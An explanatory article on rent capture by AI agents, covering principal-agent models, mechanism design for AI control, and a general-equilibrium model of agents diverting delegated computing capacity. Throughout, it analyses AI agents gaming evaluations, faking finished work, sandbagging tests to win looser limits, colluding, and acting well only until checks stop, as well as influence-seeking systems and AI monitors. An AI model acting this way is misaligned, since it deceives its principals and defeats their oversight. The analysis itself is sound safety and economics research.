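# Rent capture by AI agents and the human share of economic output

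## Rents, the human share and the human frontier

Rent capture by AI agents would occur if AI systems that control money, computing power or factories kept or redirected part of what those resources produce, leaving people with less than the economy could have provided. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions over many steps with little human direction. Economists have long studied the human version of this problem in work on monopoly, land ownership and the difficulty of getting a manager or broker to serve the person who hired them (the principal). Research on the AI version is recent and consists mostly of theoretical models.

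Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, describes the conventional economic view, in which people are agents who absorb consumption spending and supply labour, while machines are objects that absorb investment spending. In this view, machines cannot decide where output goes. Models of rent capture drop that restriction, so they need terms for what a machine could gain and what people could lose.

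### Economic rent

An economic rent is a payment to the holder of a resource or position above what it takes to keep that resource in its present use. It has little to do with the rent on a flat. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 2 Technology and incentives* gives the example of a person choosing between a concert and babysitting. The concert is worth $55 to them and the ticket costs $25, a net benefit of $30. Babysitting, their best alternative, pays $40 and they put the cost of the effort at $18, a net benefit of $22. The economic rent from the concert is the difference, $8. If the venue raised the ticket price by $7, the person would still go, and the venue would capture most of the rent. If it raised the price by $9, they would babysit instead. The same test works for land, skills or equipment, where rent means earnings beyond those of the next best use, as in the Regulation Body of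 Knowledge's glossary entry *Economic Rent*.

Public-finance economists treat rent as a separate kind of income because removing it need not end the activity behind it. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), contrast it with the normal return to capital, the risk-adjusted return an investor requires before making an investment. Taxing normal returns therefore discourages investment, while taxing rents does not change behaviour. Korinek and Lockwood concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, since a large profit today may only be the reward for a risk taken years ago.

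Rents have several sources. A seller earns a monopoly rent when competition is too weak to force its price down to cost. Similarly, an inventor earns what CORE Econ calls an "innovation rent" when rivals cannot copy a cheaper method, so the inventor can sell at their price and keep the difference. A scarcity rent is income from owning something whose supply cannot expand. When land prices in a city centre rise, for example, landowners earn more, but the amount of land stays the same. Korinek and Lockwood expect radio spectrum, orbital slots and certain unique datasets to earn scarcity rents as well.

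An agency rent is the extra payoff an agent gets because its principal cannot fully see or control what it does. For example, a manager collects an agency rent by flying first class at the shareholders' expense. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a machine version in which a firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task. The unauthorised task raises a score that the agent values and the owner does not, for example by passing an evaluation without solving the problem the evaluation was meant to test. Diversion is this use of delegated resources for something the principal did not want.

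Diversion makes agency rents hard to measure. When a monopolist overcharges, much of what buyers lose becomes the seller's income. But if an AI agent spends ten of its hundred hours of computing time gaming a test, the firm loses ten hours of output and no other person receives it. The agent gains a higher score, which has no market price, so measuring the agent's rent is not a reliable way to estimate how much people lose.

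### Capture without ownership

A machine can collect a rent in this sense without legally owning anything. This idea builds on Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and argues that real authority comes from having the information. Pinter's firm owner has all the formal authority and even knows what the AI agent values, but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity or reverse an allocation once the agent has carried it out.

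*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) takes the separation further. In its model, a machine is a unit of hardware together with an AI that decides how much of the machine's output becomes new hardware and how much becomes consumption goods. People always own the firms and the electricity supply, but if the AIs direct all output into more machines, the economy makes nothing for those owners to buy.

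In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) models AI agents that run farms. Each agent chooses what share of its final output to send to people and uses the rest to expand the farm. An agent that puts weight α on sharing and a weight of one on keeping sends the fraction α/(1 + α), which is half if α is 1, a fifth if α is 0.25, and nothing if α is zero. The share people receive depends only on α, a parameter in the agent's preferences, and not on who legally owns the farm. AI agents could therefore capture rents without legal ownership, though ownership would give them more ways to do so.

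### Two ways to divide output

An economy's output can be divided by use into human consumption, machine absorption and other investment. Machine absorption is output that runs, replaces or multiplies machines, whether or not it later serves people. Other investment includes houses, bridges and tools that no AI controls. A new data centre counts as machine absorption even if its only purpose is to raise human consumption next year, because nobody can be sure when it is built which purpose it will end up serving.

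Output can also be divided by claimant, among workers, human owners and machines. The human share is the part of total output that people consume or own, whether it comes from wages, property or transfers. Debates about automation pay far more attention to the labour share, which is the part of national income paid for work. If wages fell from 60% of income to 30% while people's property income rose from 40% to 70%, the labour share would halve but the human share would stay at 100%.

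Korinek and Lockwood offer a model in which both divisions are easy to follow. A single AI entity owns all the capital. Each period it spends part of gross output on its own goals, which do nothing for people. The government taxes what is left, people consume the tax revenue, and the entity reinvests the rest. Suppose the entity starts a period with capital of 80 and ends it with gross output of 100, which includes the capital that has not worn out. It spends 10 on its own goals. The best tax rate for people in this model equals the rate at which they discount the future, around 4%, so they get 3.6 of the remaining 90 and the other 86.4 becomes next period's capital. Net output is 20, the 100 minus the initial 80, and people consume 18% of it. Their consumption grows by 8% a period because the capital does.

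Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the AI entity could represent either an autonomous machine or a few human owners who already consume about as much as they want and reinvest the rest. With human owners, the division of output by use would be the same, but the machines' share in the division by claimant would be zero. So a finding that people consume a small share of output doesn't show whether the gains went to machines or to their human owners.

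### Share and level

A falling share is compatible with a rising level. The figures below assume that people consume all they receive.

| Total output | Human share | Human consumption | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| 300 | 40% | 120 | 180 |
| 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 |
| 300 | 25% | 75 | 225 |

When output triples and the human share drops from 90% to 40%, people consume a third more than before. At 25% they consume a sixth less. The break-even share is the old share divided by the growth factor, here 30%, and with a tenfold rise in output it would be 9%. A forecast that machines will take most of the economy therefore says nothing about whether people become poorer until it comes with a forecast of growth. (If the human population grows too, the break-even share per person is higher.)

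In the bottom row, a transfer of 15 from the remaining 225 would restore people to where they started. Economists often make the same point about technology in general. As Economists for Inclusive Prosperity's *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence* puts it, progress brings net gains, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. That works if the winners are shareholders whom a government can tax, but it is much less clear how anyone would recover resources that machines had already used to make more machines.

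### The human frontier

The human frontier is the greatest human welfare that the available technology and resources allow. Ely and Szentes give its simplest form, using consumption as the measure of welfare. Output depends on hardware and a fixed supply of electricity, and the economy must replace its hardware out of that output. Consumption is therefore output minus hardware, and it peaks where one more unit of hardware adds one unit of output, just enough to replace it.

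The production function is left general, but suppose, for round numbers, that output is 20 times the square root of the hardware. Consumption is then highest with 100 units of hardware, when output is 200 and consumption is 100. With 225 units, output rises to 300 and consumption falls to 75. With 400 units, output is 400 and people consume nothing. Output rises at every step, so someone watching only that figure would think the economy was doing very well.

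An economy can fall short of the human frontier because resources are wasted or because they shift from people to machines. Suppose 100 units of energy are available and people could use them all. If people get 60, machines get 20 and AI agents use up the other 20 obstructing one another, a bargain that every party would accept could give both people and machines more. If people get 60 and machines get 40, people are just as far from their frontier, but they can gain only at the machines' expense, which requires somebody with the power to take resources back.

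The line between waste and a shift depends on whether machines have interests that count. In Ely and Szentes's model, nobody benefits from the excess hardware, so it is waste. If we credit the machines with an interest in multiplying, the same 225 units of hardware look like a shift.

### The first welfare theorem

Economists expect markets to avoid waste mainly because of the first welfare theorem. Under this theorem, any competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if everything that matters to anyone has a price, buyers and sellers take prices as given, and people always prefer somewhat more to what they have. Pareto efficiency means that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off.

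The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a feasible alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who prefers their new bundle must have been unable to afford it, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have used the money left over to buy something slightly better. The alternative therefore costs more in total than the existing allocation. But profit-seeking firms have already chosen the most valuable feasible production plan, so no feasible alternative can cost more. The theorem implies nothing about distribution. An economy in which one person consumes nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, so even a perfect market would not protect against a low human share.

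*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, April 2026) examines what happens to this theorem when machines act with some autonomy. It sorts AI systems into four categories. Tools are directed by technology and assigned limits, while delegates choose on behalf of a principal. Agents count in welfare comparisons because they function as self-directed decision-makers, and welfare subjects count because they may be sentient. If every AI system is a tool and the other assumptions hold, the classical theorem holds unchanged.

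The proof relies on people having already bought anything better that they could afford, and this step fails when a delegate does the buying. Suppose two products have the same price and a person values the first at 10 and the second at 8, but the shopping agent's learned score rates them 9 and 11. The agent buys the second, and the person loses 2. Perrier derives a ceiling on such losses from the gap between the agent's score and the person's valuation. Here the gap is 3 for the product bought and −1 for the other, so the loss can be at most 4, the difference between the two. The calculation requires the score and the valuation to be on a common scale, which real shopping agents do not supply.

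*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) says that prices still reflect what people want despite errors like this if each consumer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Agents that share a bias towards one marketplace would violate the second condition, and shared biases seem likely when millions of people rely on the same few models.

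AI also makes some of the theorem's other assumptions less realistic. The theorem takes preferences as given, but an AI firm might sell a cheap service while changing what its customers want. It requires buyers to pay for the quality they get, which they can't reliably do when AI-generated certificates make genuine and fraudulent goods look alike. It also assumes that no one can influence prices, which is false once an AI system is large enough to move them.

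Perrier proves that efficiency returns if prices, rights or institutions cover all of these channels, but the conditions are severe. They include priced provenance, liability, quality and alignment in every exchange, and a penalty that makes a wayward delegate choose as its principal would have. The second condition nearly assumes that the problem is already solved. The theorem is more useful as a checklist of what can go wrong. Perrier states that if a condition fails, efficiency is no longer guaranteed, but the outcome may still be efficient.

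### Whose welfare counts

Average consumption, which most of these models use, is an incomplete measure of wellbeing even for people. Suppose ten people consume 9 each. If nine of them drop to 5 and the tenth rises to 75, the average rises to 12 even though nine people consume less. Work may also give people structure and social ties that money does not replace, as Korinek and Lockwood note in discussing whether governments should tie transfers to employment. Perrier draws on the capability tradition in philosophy and economics, which judges lives by what people are able to do and be, and argues that satisfying a preference somebody else has induced is worth less than satisfying one's own.

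Including machines in the count could change which economy ranks higher. If only people count, an economy that gives people 130 units and machines 100 is better than one that gives people 120 and machines 180. If machines count at all, neither economy is a Pareto improvement on the other, so ranking them requires weights. The economy with 120 for people ranks higher once a unit for machines is worth more than an eighth of a unit for people. The weight on machines might not be small. Human biology limits how much joy a person can feel and how much anyone can benefit from extra resources, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* raises the possibility that conscious machines would escape such limits.

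Korinek and Lockwood give their AI entity no weight in social welfare, and Ely and Szentes likewise define efficiency by human consumption. These are modelling choices, and neither paper presents them as findings about machine minds. Perrier takes no position on whether any AI system has welfare. Perrier's companion paper on the second welfare theorem, *Post-AGI Economies* (June 2026), does require institutions to fix who counts, or at least to adopt a stable rule for deciding it. This is hard because an AI agent can copy itself, merge with another or split. If each copy counted separately, an agent could enlarge its claim on the economy by copying itself.

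## What an AI agent can gain from being hard to monitor

An AI agent can divert resources only if its principal cannot cheaply check or control what it does. Economists have studied this problem with human agents since the 1970s, using principal-agent models. These models quantify the agent's gain and show which features of a job make it large.

### The standard model

An agent can have two advantages over its principal. With hidden action, also called moral hazard, the principal sees the result but not what the agent did to get it. With hidden information, the agent knows something the principal doesn't before it starts, such as how hard the job is. Suppose a job costs an agent either 1 or 3, and only the agent knows which. A principal who needs the job done must offer 3, so an agent with a cost of 1 keeps a rent of 2.

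In a simple model of hidden action, a project either succeeds or fails. It succeeds with probability P if the agent works and with a lower probability p if the agent slacks. Working costs the agent c. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, so the contract can offer only a base payment and a bonus b for success.

The agent takes the job only if it expects at least as much as from its best alternative, which we can set at zero. This is the participation constraint. The incentive constraint requires working to pay at least as well as slacking. Leaving out the base payment, the agent gets Pb − c if it works and pb if it slacks, so the bonus must satisfy

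b ≥ c/(P − p).

One more assumption, limited liability, stops the principal from taking money from the agent, so the base payment cannot fall below zero. The cheapest contract that gets the agent to work therefore has no base payment and a bonus of exactly c/(P − p). The agent expects to receive Pc/(P − p). Subtracting the cost of effort leaves

Pc/(P − p) − c = pc/(P − p),

which is the agency rent. It equals p times the bonus, or what the agent could have expected to collect by slacking.

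If P is 0.9, p is 0.6 and c is 1, the bonus is 3.33, the agent's expected pay is 3, and its rent is 2. If the principal adds an inspection that exposes half of a slacker's lucky successes and never flags an agent that worked, a slacker collects the bonus with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. The bonus falls to 1.67, expected pay to 1.5 and the rent to 0.5, so the inspection is worth buying if it costs less than 1.5 per project. An inspection that exposed every lucky success would eliminate the rent.

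The rent can also understate the loss from weak monitoring. If success is worth 8 to the principal, effort adds 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and costs 1. But without the inspection, the principal would have to pay 3 to get that effort, so they let the agent slack. The economy loses the difference of 1.4, which nobody gains. Jensen and Meckling's 1976 account of agency costs, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI, calls this the residual loss. Agency costs also include what the principal spends on monitoring and what the agent spends on guaranteeing its own good behaviour.

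The agent keeps this rent because its liability is limited. If it could pay 2 up front for the job, the principal could offer the same bonus and the agent would gain nothing overall. According to *Providing Certainty* (2026), an agent without limited liability gets no rent in the standard models, because the principal can lower its wage by the same amount whatever the outcome. The paper also constructs a model in which such an agent still gets a rent, because cutting its payment makes the agent harder to motivate.

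### When the agent is software

A program has no obvious outside option, since it can't resign and join a rival. But in the example, a worse outside option would not let the principal pay less, because the agent already expected 2 more than its existing one gave.

It is less clear what a "payment" to software would be. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) suggests computing power, which an AI needs to run. The agent's rent would then be extra computing power it could use for its own purposes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) uses tenure, the prospect of remaining in service, without claiming that the agent wants it as a person would. A payment could also be just a number in training, which costs the owner nothing. Limited liability then no longer holds, because the owner can subtract points from a program that has no money. The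 owner pays no rent in cash in this case but can still lose whatever output the agent diverts.

Sometimes a person collects the rent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an AI service that chooses which language model to run and how many tokens (small chunks of text) to use on a task. If the customer can't see these choices, the service can save money by doing the job less well. The paper derives the point at which a more generous contract makes the service switch models. It calibrates the theory on six pairs of models, and simple learning algorithms for both sides settle close to the predicted contract. If a company owns such a service, the rent goes to its shareholders. Hanson compared this to slavery, in which owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. An AI would become rich only from whatever its owner failed to take.

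Software should be easier to check than a person in some ways, because an owner can run a thousand copies on tasks with known answers and retrain the model if the results are bad. Perfect retraining would remove the conflict of interest and reduce c to zero. But Hadfield and Koh compare specifying a reward for an AI to writing a contract, which can never cover every case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them without solving the problem. An agent may also act on a seller's web page that its principal never saw and would not have trusted.

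*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that an AI agent can have private information even though its owner can inspect every number inside it, because seeing the agent's internal states isn't enough to infer its intent reliably. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

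### The dispute over the size of the rents

The debate over whether agency problems with AI could become catastrophic began with *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Its first half is about goals that are easy to measure. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and a system that learns by trial and error will use whichever works. For a while, people would notice such failures and correct the measures. Christiano expects that the corrections would eventually become too complicated for people to reason about and would themselves depend on automated systems with measurable targets.

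The second half is about systems that seek influence. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that aimed to gain influence would also score well, because good scores lead to deployment. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. They might be common, because influence is useful for many goals and the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, and it might settle on roughly the right goal before the system is sophisticated enough to score well as a way to gain influence. In the scenario, influence-seeking systems at first make money for themselves and their owners by being useful. Later, a war or a cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they no longer need to.

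The economist Robin Hanson thought this clashed with what economists know about agents. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson 2019) argues that if we do twice as much of an activity, we plausibly lose about twice as much to agency failures and agents gain about twice as much in rents. Agents in economic models are usually perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet their rents are typically modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom, and says it is far from obvious that the child does worse with smarter advisers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to argue for it.

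The rent formula supports Hanson as long as capability leaves P and p alone.

| Case | c | p | P | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original job | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Job twice the size | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent works at half the cost | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Half the cost, better at faking success | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4 |

Doubling the job doubles the rent, as Hanson expects, and a more efficient agent earns less rent. But if the agent also gets better at making unfinished work look finished, p rises to 0.8 and the rent is twice the original, despite the efficiency gain. So rents could rise even as agents become more efficient, if agents get better at faking work faster than people get better at catching them.

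Christiano replied that the standard models make the principal infinitely smart too. A principal who can't follow the agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one without the agent's information. Hanson answered that only certain information causes trouble, mainly information about the agent's ability and effort, and that smarter people don't seem to be worse agents. According to Hanson, some models pair a principal of limited rationality with a perfectly rational agent, and they show no huge additional rents.

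Carlier and Davidson reviewed the literature to see who was right. Despite long searches and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They also found that small changes to the models' assumptions can change the conclusions. The existing work therefore neither predicts large AI rents nor rules them out.

The standard models also assume away the worst outcomes. Their principal knows every action the agent could take and can always refuse to hire it, so delegating never leaves the principal worse off. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson a counterexample. Suppose a principal rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide and expects it to use carbon capture. If a chemical reaction would also cut carbon dioxide but kill everyone, and the principal has never thought of it, the principal may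 end up paying the agent to set it off. Economists rarely write models in which the principal overlooks such an action, because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumption. Hanson objected that supply and demand is also a simple model, and a useful one. That's fair, but we can't learn from a model of this kind whether a real principal has overlooked something.

In answer to another question from the review, Christiano said the scenario doesn't require enormous rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and people would probably be richer too unless a conflict followed. The damage would come later, when the AI systems used their wealth to compete with people for influence or resources. In the terms of the first section, Christiano expects the human level to rise while the human share falls, with a risk that the level then falls as well. Principal-agent models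 can estimate how much wealth AI agents might accumulate, but they don't cover what the agents would do with it.

The models also assume that courts enforce contracts, which might not hold if AI systems became more powerful than the institutions meant to restrain them. Carlier and Davidson respond that people would soon stop using AIs that ignored their contracts. This seems insufficient to me as a general answer, because people can't drop an agent for cheating unless they notice that it cheats.

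### Competition between agents

Agents competing for work might bid away their rents. Carlier and Davidson think competition between AI agents might be unusually strong because copying an AI is much easier than training another human expert. A principal could hold an auction and pick the agent with the smallest incentive problem.

Competition between identical agents doesn't remove the rent in the model above. Suppose a rival offers to work for a bonus of 2.5 instead of 3.33. It would get 0.9 × 2.5 − 1 = 1.25 by working and 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 by slacking, so it would slack. A principal who does this calculation will turn the offer down. An auction helps if some agents have lower costs or are easier to check, but copies of the same model have the same costs and the same weaknesses. Copies may also coordinate more easily, and Hanson lists coordination between agents among the things that make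 agency problems worse.

Competition between principals could increase their dependence on agents. Christiano replied to the child monarch example that the child suffers when a neighbouring king hires much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to advisers whose work the child can't follow. Hanson's comparison involves only one principal choosing from a better pool of agents, so it omits this effect.

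A principal may also knowingly accept some diversion. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a somewhat misaligned agent can still be worth using if its abilities open up better opportunities. If a principal can earn 50 alone and an agent can earn 100 while diverting 20, the principal gains 30 by delegating and has no reason to switch the agent off.

### The cost of checking

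Whether agents get better at faking work depends partly on how much of their work people can check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and attention. They note that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose output a person can judge in seconds. Longer and more consequential tasks take much longer to check.

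Firms may deploy agents on such tasks anyway, because they keep the gains while other people share the risk. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, since people become experts by doing the junior work that AI replaces. Those who can still check agents' work, or who own reliable data to check it against, would earn more. When checking is expensive, these people earn a scarcity rent, and the agent or its owner earns an agency rent. The human share of output could therefore fall less than the amount of diversion suggests, although most people would not receive the scarcity rent.

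This argument assumes that machines can't do most of the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI gives false confidence because the systems share blind spots. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%, but if they miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing. The overlap between different AI systems' blind spots has to be measured, and it probably varies by task.

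*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) uses data on AI models to study the trade-off between the provider's rent and the cost of inspection. It calculates the cheapest contract that makes a provider supply the best model in the dataset, then varies the size of the test suite. More informative tests are expected to reduce the rent, but the principal does best by minimising the sum of rent and inspection costs, which usually means tolerating some rent.

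A small improvement in an AI's reliability can also lead its user to stop checking its work altogether. Suppose a task costs 10 when a worker does it and 1 when an AI does. Checking the AI's work costs 2 and catches every error, and the worker then redoes the failed task. An uncaught error costs 30. If the AI makes errors at rate e, using it costs 3 + 10e with checks and 1 + 30e without them. Checking is cheaper at an error rate of 11% (4.1 against 4.3) but not at 9% (3.9 against 3.7). So when the error rate falls from 11% to 9%, uncaught errors rise from none to 9% of tasks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows that such jumps arise generally when checking is costly and don't depend on particular formulas. An agent that behaves well until the checks stop would benefit from them.

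The cost of human oversight also depends on how many agents one person can supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats this as an open question whose answer depends on fatigue and the acceptable error rate. It expects oversight to cost more for sensitive tasks than for routine ones. Owners choose how much oversight to buy, and in Pinter's model, covered in the next section, they do not necessarily buy too little.

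### Designing rewards for agents with unknown goals

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to the rules that would produce it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. A successful mechanism has to make an agent report its preferences and abilities honestly and then follow instructions. It must also deter the agent from combining misreporting with disobedience, for example by pretending to be weak and then using the abilities it hid.

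Rewards in this framework can be free and unlimited, because a higher score in training need not cost money. The human therefore pays no wage and loses only when the agent takes the wrong action. Suppose an agent manages a budget. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and only the agent will find out what it is, but the agent prefers to spend $250,000 more than that. The human's loss is the error in millions of dollars, squared. Without the agent, the human's best choice is to spend $500,000 every time, for an average loss of 0.083. Letting the agent spend without a limit lowers the average loss to 0.063. Capping its spending at $750,000 lowers the average loss to 0.042 and halves the average overspend to $125,000. A simple limit can therefore avoid a good part of the loss without monitoring individual decisions.

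The right cap depends on how biased the agent is, and developers try to learn about their models through tests before deployment. A capable agent can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak agent can't pass a test that is beyond it. If more capable agents are less biased, this asymmetry lets the human solve the problem by giving looser caps to agents with higher scores. No agent then gains by failing, and the result is as good as if the human had known everything from the start.

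If more capable agents are more biased, testing achieves nothing. Suppose a weaker model overspends by $100,000 and a stronger one by $400,000. The human would like to cap them at $900,000 and $600,000, but the stronger model could deliberately fail the test to get the looser cap. If the human is equally likely to face either model, the best policy is a single cap of about $710,000 whatever the test results, which is too tight for the weaker model and too loose for the stronger one. Which case is closer to reality depends on whether AI systems become better or worse aligned as they improve, which the theory takes as given.

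Understanding an agent better also has value. With no cap, the expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the human's beliefs about it. If bias is measured in millions of dollars, an agent that is certain to overspend by $200,000 produces an expected loss of 0.04, while one that is equally likely to overspend by nothing or by $400,000 produces an expected loss of 0.08. Bergemann and colleagues show that, with the best cap and under some technical conditions, better alignment and better understanding each make the other more valuable. A better-aligned agent gets more freedom, so knowing how it will use that freedom matters more.

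Using several agents gives the human more options, such as scoring each agent's report against the others' reports. In an example with two agents, one that has seen a "high" signal expects a score of 5/9 if it reports truthfully and 1/3 if it lies. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number makes this difference bigger than anything the agent could gain by lying. In theory, this method can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of. But the designer must know what each type of agent believes about the others, and the result guarantees only that honesty is one possible equilibrium, which does not rule out collusion.

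Another method ties each agent's reward to the difference between the two agents' actions. If one agent errs upwards by 0.2 and the other downwards by 0.2, a suitable reward can shrink both errors to 0.02, or as close to zero as the designer likes. The method works because the designer knows how one agent's bias relates to the other's, and so can infer both from a small disagreement. If the biases could be any pair of numbers, the method would no longer guarantee such small errors.

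A weaker AI could also supervise a stronger one. In this version, the weak monitor can see how biased the strong agent is but has a bias of its own. Giving the monitor more power corrects more of the strong agent's bias but replaces it with the monitor's. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the strong agent's is either zero or 0.3. If the strong agent is biased less than about 9% of the time, the human does best by letting the monitor only approve or reject it. Between about 9% and 12%, the monitor should choose which actions to permit. Above about 12%, the monitor should set the strong agent's rewards.

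Bergemann and colleagues do find a set of rewards that gets perfect behaviour from the strong agent without the human knowing the monitor's exact bias. The rewards rely on a threat that if the monitor misreports, the strong agent will have a reason to take an extreme action in some situations, which the monitor would hate. In theory the threat is never carried out, but in practice one mistaken report could trigger an action far worse for people than the original bias, so I doubt anyone would want to use these rewards where the stakes are high.

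Checking an AI agent's work takes resources even if rewarding the agent does not, because a reward can respond only to what the evaluator can measure. The human can get the ideal outcome if the evaluator can measure both the agent's action and the relevant facts about the world exactly, but rewards of any size make no difference if the evaluator can measure neither.

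## Whether market prices restrain diversion

An agent that diverts computing capacity gives up the business income that the capacity would have earned. If the agent values that income at all, prices might limit diversion even where the owner monitors too little to remove the agency rent. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies this in a general equilibrium model, where wages and output adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Prices do limit diversion in the model, but they can fail to do so when diversion by many agents endangers the whole economy.

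### The agent's choice

The economy consists of many identical firms, all owned by people, and each firm has AI capacity A. The firm's AI agent moves first and divides A into useful work a and diversion b, and the owner cannot overrule this split. The owner then hires workers, who produce output together with the useful AI. Finally, a loss may hit all firms at once and destroy part of their output.

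The agent values two things, the profit its firm can expect to keep and a proxy score from the unauthorised task. It chooses b to maximise

m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Here m is the fraction of income that people can expect to keep after accounting for the chance of a common loss, and ψ is the weight on the proxy score. Because of the logarithm, each further unit of diversion adds less to the score, and the gain from another unit has fallen to half its initial value by the time the agent has diverted b₀.

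At the best split, moving a little more capacity in either direction gains the agent nothing. This gives the first-order condition

m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Y is output, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI work rises by 1%. The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work at market wages, and the right side is the extra score from one more unit of diversion. If the left side is at least as large as the right when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing, even if its objective is misaligned.

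### How prices discourage diversion

Suppose every agent halves its useful work in an economy where the exponent on labour is 0.4 and the exponent on useful AI is 0.2. Output falls by 13%. Firms want fewer workers at the old wage, but the number of workers is fixed, so the wage also falls by 13%. The remaining useful AI is scarcer and has cheaper labour to work with, so one more unit of it adds 74% more profit than before, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

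In this example, most of the increase comes from diminishing returns inside the firm. Scarcity alone would have raised the return by 59% at the old wage, and the fall in wages raises it further.

The wage effect also weakens as AI takes over more tasks, but diversion does not necessarily rise. In one version of the model, Pinter lowers the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55% and holds AI capacity fixed. Output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%, but diversion drops from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6% because useful AI work earns more. The labour share falls but the human share does not, because people own the firms.

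All of this requires the agent to give profit some weight, because an agent that valued only its proxy score would divert everything at any wage.

### How shared risk weakens the restraint

Pinter assumes that diversion anywhere raises the chance of a loss everywhere. An agent's unauthorised actions may damage systems outside its own firm, or a fault at one firm may spread through software that many firms share. As an example of such spread, Pinter cites research that detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals immediately after a faulty CrowdStrike update.

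If X is average diversion per firm, the probability of a common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. People keep a fraction ρ of output if the loss happens and all of it otherwise, so m = 1 − q + ρq.

Each agent is too small to affect q noticeably, so it takes the risk as given. But when other agents divert more, q rises and m falls, and useful work becomes less rewarding because the firm may lose the income from it. The proxy score stays the same. For example, a coding agent that gets credit for passing a test today keeps it whatever happens to the firm's sales next month. Diversion by some agents therefore encourages diversion by others, which Pinter calls aggregate-risk feedback.

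### An economy with three possible outcomes

In Pinter's main example, capacity is 1 and output is 1 if no agent diverts anything. The labour exponent is 0.4, the AI exponent is 0.2, b₀ is 0.1 and the proxy weight is 0.023. The risk sensitivity is 5, and a common loss leaves people with 1% of output. With these values, three levels of diversion satisfy all the conditions.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
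|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Output before any loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Expected fraction kept (m) | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.023 |
| Profit from one more unit of useful AI, before any loss | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| The same, multiplied by m | 0.177 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Expected human consumption | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.015 |

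Market prices restrain diversion throughout. The profit from another unit of useful AI is about five times larger in the high outcome than in the low one. But the fraction of that profit that people can expect to keep is about 38 times smaller, so useful work is far less attractive to the agent in the high outcome.

People expect to consume 0.86 in the low outcome and 0.015 in the high one, although the technology and the agents' objectives are the same in both. The common loss destroys the difference, and none of it goes to machines, so the economy falls short of the human frontier because of waste. Output measured before the loss falls by only a third, which leaves out most of the damage.

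The outcome depends on how much diversion agents expect from one another. If they expect slightly less than the middle level, they divert less than they expected, and repeated revisions lower the forecast to 0.03. If they expect slightly more, the revisions raise it to 0.87. Pinter cautions that this describes how forecasts would change under one simple rule and is not a theory of how an economy would move over time.

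Small differences in the agents' objectives can greatly change how much they divert. Low-diversion and high-diversion outcomes are both possible for proxy weights between about 0.0167 and 0.0272. As the weight rises past the upper limit, diversion in the best available outcome jumps from about 15% of capacity to about 90%, because only the high-diversion outcome remains.

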